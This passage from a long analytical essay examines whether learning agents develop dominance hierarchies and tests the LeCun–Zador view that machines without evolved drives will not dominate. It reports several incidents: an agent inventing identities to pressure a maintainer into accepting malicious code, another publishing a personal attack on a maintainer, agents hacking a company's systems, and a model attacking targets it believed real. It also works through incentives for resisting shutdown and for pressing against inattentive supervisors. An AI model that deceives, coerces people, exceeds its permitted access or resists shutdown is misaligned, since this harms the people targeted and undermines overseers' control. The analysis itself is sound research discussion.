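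A label can affect a simple judgement in the same way. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), pairs of models rated the sentiment of film reviews and then saw each other's ratings. The model labelled junior deferred in 59 per cent of trials and the one labelled senior in 24 per cent. A less capable model deferred in 78 per cent of trials whatever its label, perhaps because weaker models change their answers more readily. Here too, the experimenter assigned the ranks. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) builds a dominant agent into the rules of a shared-resource game. In sample runs of the "boss" version, that agent took slightly more than its subordinates.

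### Authority in a simulated village

*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds to test a theory of rural society by the Chinese sociologist Fei Xiaotong. The study did not assign ranks to the agents. Two families had six members each, and the other six agents had no family. In each round the agents formed communities, discussed who should produce what, and suggested how others should divide their labour. Each agent then made its own choice. The program pooled the goods within each community and shared them out according to the members' preferences.

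Ji and colleagues measured an agent's authority by how closely others' choices matched its suggestions. Authority remained unequal throughout, with no sign of levelling out. The agents that made the most suggestions had the most authority, and adding the number of suggestions to the statistical model raised the explained variation from about 10 to 70 per cent. Part of this link follows from the measure, because an agent that makes no suggestions scores zero.

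This kind of authority is not dominance, because an agent that accepts a suggestion about farm work hasn't given up a contested resource. Agents with more authority also had not accumulated significantly higher payoffs. Another study, *TerraLingua* (2026), likewise uses the label "dominance hierarchy" for lasting deference that strengthens one agent's leadership, which need not involve a contested resource either.

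The village also started with a lot of social structure. The program set the families, the initial levels of trust and a minimum level of protection for kin. After each round, every agent was prompted to rate how much respect the others had shown and how much they had tried to command, to judge their conduct morally, and to update its trust in them. Another prompt described other agents as allies, neutrals or adversaries. Members of one family directed 6.9 per cent of their suggestions at the other family and 34.3 per cent at the agents without families, although the two groups were the same size. But the agents knew who belonged to which family, and human writing contains plenty of advice about trusting relatives.

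When Ji and colleagues removed the steps for rating, judging and trusting others, average authority fell by 70 per cent with the model DeepSeek-V3 and by 39 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. They argue that the hierarchy therefore comes from the agents' design, not from a general habit of cooperation acquired in tuning. The result is also compatible with the models imitating human social life, because the removed steps were prompts about respect, command and trust, and an imitating model would show less of this behaviour without those prompts.

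With DeepSeek-V3, most of the fall in authority may simply reflect fewer suggestions to others. These dropped from 44 to 14 per cent of all suggestions, nearly the same proportional fall as in authority. With Gemini, the share barely changed, so something else must have reduced its authority.

Ji and colleagues also report the experiment with GPT-4o-mini, but most of its figures in this comparison match DeepSeek-V3's to the last digit. Two different models would hardly ever produce identical figures, so a reporting error is likely, and the agreement shouldn't count as a replication. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the influence of the training data.

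### Coercion without a hierarchy

A language-model agent has also put pressure on a real person. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, asked several models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

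Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. The test gave it a goal and open internet access, with some of the usual safety filters off. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents also exceeded their permitted limits in runs without this fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5.

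The agent used pressure to get its task done, and no hierarchy was involved. The agent and the maintainer were not competing for a resource, the maintainer never learned to yield, and rank would not have helped the agent. The agent may well have learned from human writing to invent supporters, but it used the tactic where it served the task.

Anthropic (2026) mentions a similar case in a review of such failures. After a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an autonomous agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision.

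AISI's later experiments show why a model's explanations are a poor guide to its motives. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the July test in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results with other companies' models. The thoughts that Sugarscape agents wrote before attacking deserve the same caution.

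### How to tell imitation from discovery

Experimenters could test whether an agent follows the payoffs or the words by changing each independently. A neutral prompt might use the payoffs of Chicken, call the two actions K and M, and leave out attack, death and feelings. A second prompt could use misleading names, so that "attack" means yielding and "wait" means refusing to yield. Against a rival that always yields, an agent guided by payoffs would choose "wait", while one guided by the words might still choose "attack". Models have probably read about Chicken, so unfamiliar payoffs would make the test stricter.

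Masumori and Ikegami took a small step in this direction by replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack". The agents behaved much the same, but all three versions include the word "attack", so the comparison shows only that the word "kill" wasn't essential.

Researchers could address the source of the problem by training one model on ordinary text and another on text without fights, rivalry or rank, then comparing them in the same game. The filter would have to be thorough, because traces of rank appear even in pronouns. Vijjini and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 agents in high-status roles used "we" and "our" more often than agents in low-status roles, as human leaders do. A filter strict enough to remove such traces might also remove much of what a model needs to understand the game.

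Further training on resource reward alone would test discovery more directly. Researchers could place six copies of a peaceful model in Chicken Coop, reward each only with the game's payoffs, and update their networks separately. If the copies formed a pecking order, and different copies reached the top in different runs, reward would have produced behavior that the original model did not show. A second group could receive the same training with payoffs that make pressing unprofitable. If that group also became aggressive, the payoffs could not be the reason.

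Even then, human writing could have made dominance easier to learn, so the strongest test would combine all three controls. Masumori and Ikegami, Vijjini and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues used ready-made models without further training. Their experiments can show which social behaviour a prompt brings out of a model, but not what the model would have learned from being rewarded for resources.

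## Is the learned dominance a means to an end or a habit?

The dominance these agents learn is probably closer to a habit than a deliberate means to an end. They press their claims because doing so has brought them reward. No experiment shows that they do it in order to get food, and the agents in Chicken Coop have no way to seek rank.

### What "instrumental" can mean

Suppose an agent fires at a rival beside a patch of apples. The shot is *reinforced* if the agent fires because earlier shots led to more apples. It is *goal-directed* if the agent expects the shot to lead to apples and fires because it values apples now. It is *rank-seeking* if the agent fires to become dominant, because dominance helps it get many things, including some it doesn't need yet.

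Aggression in both Gathering and Chicken Coop is clearly reinforced, since agents learned it without any direct reward for it. There is much less reason to think it is goal-directed. A player in Gathering estimates the return from each action, but not what that return consists of. Suppose a player shoots its rival out of the way, walks to an apple and eats it for 1 point. With a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates settle at 1 for eating, 0.9 for walking and 0.81 for firing. If apples become worthless, the estimate for eating falls to 0 once the player eats one. In a simple table of estimates, the one for firing stays at 0.81 until the player has gone through the sequence again. A player that had learned the sequence itself could work out immediately that firing no longer leads to a reward.

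Leibo and colleagues accept this limit. They note that this type of learning is a leading explanation for how animals form habits, so their model covers only the part of cooperative behaviour that arises "by habit".

But an agent can learn to plan without being given a model of its environment. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. From the agent's internal activity, the researchers could predict which way it would push each box, long before it did. When they altered this activity, the agent followed the altered plan. That agent had a memory and ran several rounds of computation before each move. The players in Gathering had a small network and only their current view, so they are less likely to plan, but nobody seems to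 have examined their internal activity to check.

Chicken Coop leaves even less room for planning, since each episode is a single choice. Its agents can't seek rank, because they never observe it and it can't benefit them after the current round. The experimenters work out rank from the records. Rachum and colleagues suggest that agents might start to seek dominance if they could account for how their behaviour changes what a rival learns.

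### Making the reward worthless

Psychologists have a test that separates goal-directed actions from habits. *Investigating habits* traces the test to work by Adams, Dickinson and Balleine. In an early experiment, animals learned to press a lever for a reward. The experimenter then made them dislike the reward by pairing it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the animals could press the lever again, but no reward followed.

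Withholding the reward matters because an animal that pressed, received the unpleasant food and then stopped might simply have learned something new about the lever. Without the reward, it can stop only by combining what it already knows about the lever with what it has learned about the food. Animals with limited training pressed less, so their pressing was goal-directed. An animal that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants is acting out of habit.

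Feeding an animal beforehand can also test whether its behaviour is a habit. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to drink as much as they wanted of either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Among mice with limited training, those that had drunk the earned flavour then pressed less than those that had drunk the other. Comparing the two flavours rules out fullness alone as the explanation.

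Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers may mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the test doesn't reduce the reward's value enough. Long training doesn't reliably produce habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce them in people this way, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to the value of their outcome.

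### Running the test on learning agents

A version of Gathering with two foods, apples and berries, would suit this test. A player would first learn to compete for both, then spend time alone with the apples, without a beam, until it had learned that they no longer brought reward. The experimenters would then switch learning off, bring back the rival and the beam, and count the shots near each food. A goal-directed player should fire less near the apples but not near the berries, while a habitual player should keep firing near both.

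The berries are necessary because firing carries no penalty, so even a goal-directed player would have no reason to stop if the game contained only worthless apples. The berries also show whether the new lesson has disrupted the network generally, in which case firing would fall near both foods.

Chicken Coop would need a larger change. Its agents never handle the food, so they can discover that it is worthless only by playing more rounds, which would also teach them about pressing. If the experimenters changed the payoffs and switched learning off, every agent would press as often as before, but only because it could not detect the change. Winners could instead receive a token and exchange it for reward in a separate step. The experimenters could then make the tokens worthless without changing the contests.

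In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a similar test for language-model agents as a way to study compulsive behaviour. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer, since, according to one theory, habits form only after long training. A deep Q-network could fail the test even after brief training, because it has no separate goal-directed system for a habit to replace.

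Schulz and Scheuber also warn that behaviour alone reveals little, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways. In Gathering, for instance, the agent's network might learn to give every action a low value whenever apples are in view. The agent might then fire less near apples without representing what a shot leads to. Experimenters would need to look inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did, and check whether it represents the apples that a shot will bring.

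### The nearest experiment so far

Nobody appears to have run this test on agents that learned dominance. The closest experiment uses single agents and reduces a reward without removing it. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, trained agents to reach one of two goals, worth 4 and 2 points. They then cut the better goal to 1 point and let the agents learn only in a small area around it, where leaving the area ended the episode. An agent that could predict the consequences of its moves should have headed for the other goal from everywhere else on the map.

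A learner without a model of its environment kept heading for the goal that had lost its value, as a habitual animal would. But several agents with models also failed to adapt. Wan and colleagues compared three simple planners that had learned the original task about equally well, and only one adapted. The other two mostly moved back and forth and reached neither goal, so they earned less than the habitual learner, which collected 1 point.

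Two more powerful planners, PlaNet and DreamerV2, also adapted badly. They overestimated the reduced reward if they kept their old experience, and forgot the value of the rest of the map if they discarded that experience. An agent that predicts consequences can therefore still behave as if it had a habit when its predictions are out of date.

Passing the test wouldn't prove that an agent plans, either. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an agent could pass with a *successor representation*, a record of how often each situation tends to follow from the present one. Such an agent values a situation s by adding up

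V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) r(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the discounted number of times it expects to be in situation s′ after s, and r(s′) is the reward there. If apples become worthless, their r falls to zero and the value of a shot falls with it. But if shots simply stopped removing rivals, M would be out of date and the agent would keep firing until it had relearned it. Disabling the beam as well as devaluing the apples would help to separate such an agent from a full planner.

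### Would an agent pay for useless rank?

Another test would show whether the agents had come to value rank for its own sake. In an extended Chicken Coop, agents would see their own rank and learn to buy items shown on a display. The experimenters would then remove all payoffs from the contests, give the agents time to learn this, and offer a higher rank for sale for the first time.

With the usual contest payoffs, dominating one more rival in a linear hierarchy is worth 1.4 points per round, so an agent that seeks dominance only for those payoffs should give up at most that much to get it. Once the payoffs are removed, it should give up nothing. An agent that still gave up points for dominance would be treating rank as an end. Penalizing dominance, as Rachum and colleagues propose, couldn't replace this test, because dominance would still bring reward.

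A variation could test for rank-seeking. High rank would bring food and water during training, and the agents would then need shelter for the first time. If an agent tried to gain rank before rank had ever brought it shelter, it would be using rank as a general means of getting what it needs.

The table shows what each kind of agent should do if pressing carries a small penalty and rank no longer brings any benefit.

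| Why the agent presses | Learning off | Learning on | Useless rank for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps pressing | Gradually stops | Doesn't buy |
| To get food | Stops | Stops | Doesn't buy |
| To gain rank as a means | Stops | Stops | Doesn't buy |
| Drive to dominate | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing | Buys |

A habit and a drive look the same while learning is off. They can be distinguished once learning is on, because only a drive provides its own reward for pressing.

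### When a habit works like a drive

A habit can long outlast its payoff if nothing corrects it. Suppose that in Chicken a dominant agent plays hawk 99 per cent of the time and its subordinate 1 per cent, and the 5 points for playing hawk against a dove then disappear. The subordinate still loses by playing hawk, so it learns to yield even more reliably. The dominant agent no longer gains by playing hawk, but it also loses nothing when the subordinate always yields. Under the simple learning rule that split two nearly equal learners in 20 steps, it would keep playing hawk about 99 per cent of the time indefinitely, and the dominance relationship would persist.

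Small losses would weaken the habit. If the subordinate kept trying hawk in 1 per cent of rounds, the occasional fights would bring the dominant agent down to 50 per cent after about 570 steps. If pressing also carried a 1-point penalty, the drop would take fewer than 50 steps. These figures are calculations from the payoffs, and no one has tested them on trained agents.

Maze experiments show a similar persistence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, then trained them on a different object. When the agents later had to choose between two objects, they still showed a preference for features of their first goal. In the runs analysed for this result, the second stage contained only the new object, so the agents never lost reward by going for the old one, much as an agent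 loses nothing by pressing a rival that always yields.

An agent can also come to pursue a means as if it were the goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When they reversed the ratio, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

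The agents' pursuit of keys is more like a drive than a simple habit, because they found their way to the keys through unfamiliar mazes. Agents could come to pursue rank in the same way if they could see it and if it nearly always brought food in training. The agents in Chicken Coop can't see their rank, so they can learn only to press against particular opponents.

More varied training can prevent such mistakes. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level, and the agents learned to run right and ignore the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that rare exceptions may not be enough, because an agent with the wrong goal loses very little reward if that goal seldom conflicts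 with the intended one. It helps to choose training situations in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, though some agents still learn the wrong goal. The equivalent for dominance would be to include contests in which agents can see that winning brings nothing.

Language-model agents can also keep to a familiar action after their task changes. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced an agent's task with one that made its next recorded action wrong. The longer the agents had trained on recorded examples, the more likely they were to take that action anyway. One agent correctly restated its task of putting two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding into a drawer.

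Reward doesn't always make agents repeat familiar actions, however. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), reinforcement learning made small language models more decisive without making them favor familiar actions, but only if they were already trying the right action sometimes. A dominant agent that has almost stopped playing dove may not meet that condition.

These results fit the more general argument that reward shapes an agent without necessarily becoming its goal. Reward can make an action more likely without giving the agent any concept of reward. An agent in Chicken Coop, for instance, never observes the 5 points it wins. Langosco and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for offspring but has produced people who care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have.

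The writer Gwern disputes this argument, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Whether it is depends partly on the algorithm, since an agent that plans by comparing predicted rewards does aim at reward as its model predicts it. For simpler learners, the argument is a reason to doubt that they press for the sake of food. It is also a reason not to assume that an agent rewarded only for food will end up pursuing only food.

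### What planning would change

A planner with an accurate model would stop pressing as soon as it learned the prize was worthless, if pressing carried any penalty. It could also attack without ever having been rewarded for attacking, because it could predict the result. Leibo and colleagues suggest that planning methods could let agents reason about how their rivals learn, which the agents in their own study don't do.

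Such a planner might fight its way up from a subordinate position. With the payoffs of Chicken, a subordinate that challenges a dominant rival loses 8 points more per round than it would by yielding. If the rival gives way after k rounds, the former subordinate then gains 7 points more per round than before. When the same two agents keep meeting, the challenge is worthwhile if

γᵏ > 8/15.

A planner with a discount factor of 0.99 should be willing to fight for up to 62 rounds, and one with a discount factor of 0.9 for up to 5. These limits assume the rival is a simple learner that will eventually yield. Two planners could each keep fighting, expecting the other to yield first.

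## Does this refute the view that machines without evolved drives will not seek to dominate?

The experiments refute one premise of this view, that only an evolved drive makes individuals dominate each other, but they don't show that machines will try to dominate people. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published a well-known version of the view in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*.

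### The argument, premise by premise

The argument runs as follows:

1. Animals seek dominance because natural selection gave them a drive for it.
2. Intelligence doesn't supply that drive. It is an ability to pursue goals, and it doesn't determine what the goals are.
3. Machines did not evolve, so they have no survival instinct and no impulse to dominate that grows out of one.
4. Machines will therefore not seek to dominate us of their own accord.

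LeCun and Zador support the second premise with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although males occasionally fight over them. LeCun and Zador infer that dominance-seeking is more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

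The examples suggest that intelligence alone doesn't make an animal seek dominance. Chicken Coop supports this, since its agents formed pecking orders with very little intelligence. But male and female elephants differ in what they can win as well as in their hormones. The males fight over mates, so we would see the same pattern if elephants simply learned to fight when they could gain from it.

The conclusion also requires that only evolved drives lead to dominance, a premise LeCun and Zador don't defend. The AI researcher who writes as TurnTrout makes a similar point about the article's subtitle. Even if evolution produces a survival instinct, a system that never evolved won't necessarily lack one.

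The experiments contradict this missing premise. All 300 populations in Chicken Coop formed a pecking order, although the agents had not evolved, could not die and received no reward for winning as such. Dominance behaviour therefore requires neither a survival instinct nor a drive to dominate.

A defender of this view could reply that these agents don't *seek* dominance. LeCun and Zador ask why a machine would want to take over, and an agent that never observes its own rank can't want a higher one. The subordinate still loses 2 points a round, whether or not the other agent wants dominance. The experiments contradict the view if seeking to dominate means regularly making others give way, but not if it means valuing dominance.

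LeCun has also given a reason that fits the experiments better. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he argues that AI is not designed to fight for the same resources as humans. An agent rewarded only for resources has no reason to press a claim when no resource is contested. But whether machines and people will compete for the same resources depends on how people use the machines, not on whether the machines evolved.

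### The coffee robot

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where other researchers challenged it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals can have the same reasons to protect themselves and gain power.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell pointed out that the robot's best policy is to press the button, even though it has no wish for power and no built-in survival instinct.

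Zador objected that attacking people is dangerous, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. A small calculation shows how the two points fit together. Let the coffee be worth 1 point. If the robot leaves the person alone, it fails with probability p, and if it presses the button, retaliation stops it with probability r. It can expect 1 − p in the first case and 1 − r in the second, so it should press the button if

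r < p.

In Russell's example r is zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough to make attacking worthwhile. Zador's objection makes r larger. Russell answered that changing the numbers doesn't refute the example. He was right that the robot needs no drive to attack, but Zador was right that the payoffs decide whether it does. The agents in Gathering fit both points, since they learned to shoot without any drive to do so but fired much less when apples were plentiful.

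TurnTrout later developed formal results on power-seeking that address when gaining power is the best policy across the many goals an agent might have. But these experiments show what particular agents learned from one reward.

LeCun's reply was mostly about safeguards. He wrote that the robot has no further reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to leave out protective terms in its objective or a way to correct it. He compared the worry to a warning about cars without brakes. If those measures failed, he argued, a machine built solely to stop the rogue one would defeat it.

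Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and Russell took this as proof that it had chosen the wrong objective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio thought the main disagreement was whether people can handle such mistakes. He added that more powerful agents can exploit a flawed objective more easily, which leaves less time to correct it. Bengio has since warned publicly about self-preservation and deception in advanced AI, but in January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because of his research on a technical solution.

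LeCun's replies concern what designers will add to machines, so they don't depend on evolution. He took the same approach in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, when asked about OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. But agents that break into another company's systems to carry out a task, without any drive to do so, are close to what Russell had described. LeCun may still be right that better design would have prevented the incident, but Gathering and Chicken Coop can't test that because their agents had no safeguards.

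The results do bear on another claim LeCun made in the 2019 debate, that instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. He cited the lack of domination among orangutans as evidence, but orangutans live largely alone and so have few occasions to dominate anyone. In Chicken, the strength of an incentive depends on how many points it adds, not on where it comes from. Against a rival that yields, the prize adds 5 points to the value of pressing, while a hardwired bonus of 1 point for pressing would add only 1. The hardwired bonus would, however, remain if the prize disappeared.

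### Narrow goals and selfish machines

The philosopher Maarten Boudry has defended a more detailed version of the evolutionary argument. He and Simon Friederich replied to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and between armies already subjects AI to natural selection and will make it selfish. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) accepts that AI systems vary, pass on features to their successors and succeed or fail in the market. But he argues that people decide which systems to keep, much as breeders do with dogs, and usually want friendly ones. On this view, only blind selection tends to produce selfishness.

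The agents in Chicken Coop learned to act aggressively toward their rivals without blind selection or breeding. Controlling which systems survive therefore doesn't determine what they will learn. Boudry could fairly answer that a company would notice aggressive agents and retrain or discard them, which Rachum's team had no reason to do.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry also distinguishes two meanings of "goal". The word can mean an evolved creature's drives, which hold across situations and include self-preservation, or a programmed system's narrow targets, which apply only in a particular context. Boudry thinks that fears of AI domination confuse the two.

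Agents in Chicken Coop dominated each other even though their goal was about as narrow as a goal can be: each learned to maximize its reward in a single round. A narrow goal does remove the reason to stay in operation or store resources, so Boudry's distinction is a better argument against lasting ambitions than against dominance in a particular contest.

The same applies to Boudry's argument that a language model's deception is only an appearance, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. The agents in Chicken Coop had no stake in their own propagation either. Each agent's later behaviour depended on what pressing had brought it, which was enough for it to learn to profit at a rival's expense.

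In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry recommends giving AI systems goals that apply only while they are running. Designers might also add a rule that sets the reward to zero if the system resists being shut down, but this rule could fail. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for finishing its task and zero if it accepts shutdown or is caught resisting. If it has even a 1 per cent chance of resisting unnoticed, resistance is worth 0.1 points on average, which is more than it would get by accepting shutdown. To deter resistance, the designers would have to make accepting shutdown the better option, by penalising resistance or rewarding acceptance.

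### A contest, a weapon and a small world

One objection to drawing lessons about AI from these experiments is that the designers built in the conflict. Perolat's and Leibo's teams gave their agents a beam that could temporarily remove others from the game, and Rachum and colleagues chose Chicken because it has two stable outcomes, each favoring one player. A pecking order is less surprising given these designs.

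A contest and a weapon are not drives, so this objection doesn't save the premise about evolved drives. Agents that have a weapon also don't always use it. In the commons game, they learned not to fire while apples were plentiful, and started again when apples ran short. But the objection does limit what we can infer about how often agents will seek to dominate. Zador compared the robot that kills for coffee to someone who is asked for two numbers that add up to 4 and answers 642 and −638, which is correct but which few people would think of. An agent in Chicken Coop has only two actions, so it will almost certainly find the aggressive one. An agent with thousands of options might find a peaceful solution first.

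The success rate of 300 out of 300 therefore applies to one game with one set of payoffs. To estimate how often dominance arises elsewhere, researchers would need a sample of tasks that people give to agents, chosen without regard to whether they involve conflict. They could then count how often one agent comes to yield regularly to another.

The agents were also equals competing for their own reward, whereas developers train an assistant to help people. Inequality could change the outcome in either direction. If one side lost only 1 point in a fight instead of 10, it would gain by pressing whatever its rival did, so it would always press, and the other side would do best to yield. If people lose little by overruling an agent, the agent should learn to give way to them. But if people come to depend on an agent so much that a dispute hurts them more than it hurts the agent, learning would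 favour the agent.

Training an assistant to help removes some reasons for conflict, but not all. Two assistants would be rivals if they served different people who both wanted the last seat on a flight, even though neither assistant wanted anything for itself. As calculated earlier, even full concern for each other's reward would not stop one agent from dominating the other in Chicken.

No experiment in this line of research included a person as a rival. A direct test would have a person and a learning agent repeatedly divide a resource, with both losing time whenever they disagreed. If the agent learned to hold out and the person learned to stop objecting, they would have a dominance relationship. People can also complain, leave or change the agent's reward, options that none of the simulated subordinates had.

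A pecking order is also not a bid for control. Rachum and colleagues regard dominance hierarchies as a primitive institution that keeps conflicts from escalating, and they hope to use them to help artificial agents cooperate. They suggest that people may find agents with a humanlike balance of individual and group interests easier to understand and correct. The payoffs give some support to the claim that hierarchies limit conflict, since two agents with a settled ranking in Chicken hardly ever fight.

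The benefits are unequal, since the lowest-ranking agent is worse off than it would be without a hierarchy. Still, even the highest-ranking agent controls only the outcomes of its own contests. It can't change the payoffs, stop its rivals from learning or prevent the experimenters from ending the run. The science-fiction takeovers that LeCun and Zador had in mind would require abilities that agents in Chicken Coop don't have.

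The small scale of these worlds is another reason for doubt. In 2019 LeCun wrote that machines could invent strategies in games and simple simulations, but that their learning was far too inefficient for the real world. The Hugging Face incident shows that agents can now find unplanned routes to a goal on real computer networks, but it isn't evidence of dominance. In the experiments, larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, so we can't assume that more capable learners will dominate more.

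### Agents that learn to submit

Every dominance relationship includes an agent that has learned to yield, so Chicken Coop shows machines learning to submit as often as it shows them learning to dominate. This offers little reassurance, because in a linear hierarchy of six, four of the agents do both. The second-ranked agent, for example, always yields to the first and dominates the other four. Seeing an agent yield to one rival therefore doesn't tell us how it will treat another.

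LeCun would rather build submission into AI systems. In posts quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta’s Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, he wrote that humans have evolved drives for dominance or submission, but AI assistants "will simply have hardwired drives to submit and not dominate". In 2025 he described a design in which a system can act only to complete objectives that people give it, within built-in limits. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists submission to humans and empathy among these limits, along with simple rules such as not running people over.

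*Meta AI's Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains where such drives would be in an AI system. One part of the system computes its immediate "discomfort", for example from damage or from breaking a built-in rule. Training can't alter this part. A second part learns to predict future discomfort, and the agent acts to keep total discomfort low over the long run.

Subordinates in Chicken Coop have no such rule. They yield because a fight costs them 10 points and yielding costs 2. Their submission lasts only as long as that is true, as we can see by putting a person in the dominant role. Suppose that the person presses in a share q of rounds and that the agent loses F points in a fight. With the other payoffs unchanged, the agent does better by yielding only if

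F > 5/q − 3.

| Rounds in which the person presses | Loss in a fight needed to make the agent yield |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than 2 |
| 50% | More than 7 |
| 10% | More than 47 |
| 1% | More than 497 |

With the usual loss of 10 points, the agent should start to press once the person presses in fewer than 38 per cent of rounds. A busy supervisor who seldom objects would need a very large penalty to make the agent yield. The agent might also learn to yield to attentive supervisors and press against careless ones, just as it adapts to different opponents in Chicken Coop.

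A built-in penalty would avoid this weakness. If the agent lost more than 5 points whenever it pressed against a person, whether or not the person resisted, it would do better to yield even to someone who never objected. The evidence that learned submission is conditional therefore supports LeCun's proposal.

The proposed penalty might miss some challenges by an assistant, which could press its claim in ways that nobody listed, such as stalling or making objections tedious. In Chicken Coop, the designers could catch every challenge by attaching the penalty to the action called hawk. The size of the penalty also matters, since a loss of 6 points would prevent an agent from pressing for a prize of 5 but not for one of 7. A strict ban on pressing would solve the problem of size but not the problem of unlisted behavior.

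A fixed drive would also preserve any mistake in how the designers defined submission. LeCun insisted in the 2019 debate that people must be able to update a machine's objectives. The two ideas are compatible if only people can edit the drive, but an agent that could influence those people might still influence its objectives.

In *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts"*, midian182 reports Hinton's view that machines much smarter than people will find ways around attempts to stay dominant over them. Hinton would give them "maternal instincts" so that they care about people, and LeCun called this a simplified version of his own idea. Both would add a drive, which would be unnecessary if the absence of evolved drives were enough to keep machines from dominating.

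Boudry would instead have developers build AI without any trace of self-preservation. He notes that cattle still resist slaughter after thousands of years of domestication, and suggests that developers use as their model the talking cow in a Douglas Adams novel, which wants to be eaten.

Designers would also have to decide whom the machine should obey. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants and expects that "we will still be their boss". But a staff member who always yields to the boss may act aggressively toward everyone else on the boss's orders. Bengio worried in 2019 that greedy people might use AI to gain power. A drive to submit would make a machine more useful to them.

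Experimenters could compare learned and built-in submission by adding to Chicken Coop a programmed overseer that always presses. One set of agents would learn to yield to it from the usual payoffs, and another would also lose 6 points whenever they pressed against it. The overseer would then stop pressing while the agents kept learning. Under the simple learning rule used earlier for two players, an agent from the first set that still pressed in 1 per cent of rounds would press in more than half after 11 steps. One that had stopped pressing would never discover that the overseer had changed. In the second set, the penalty would still make pressing a net loss of 1 point, so the agents should keep yielding.
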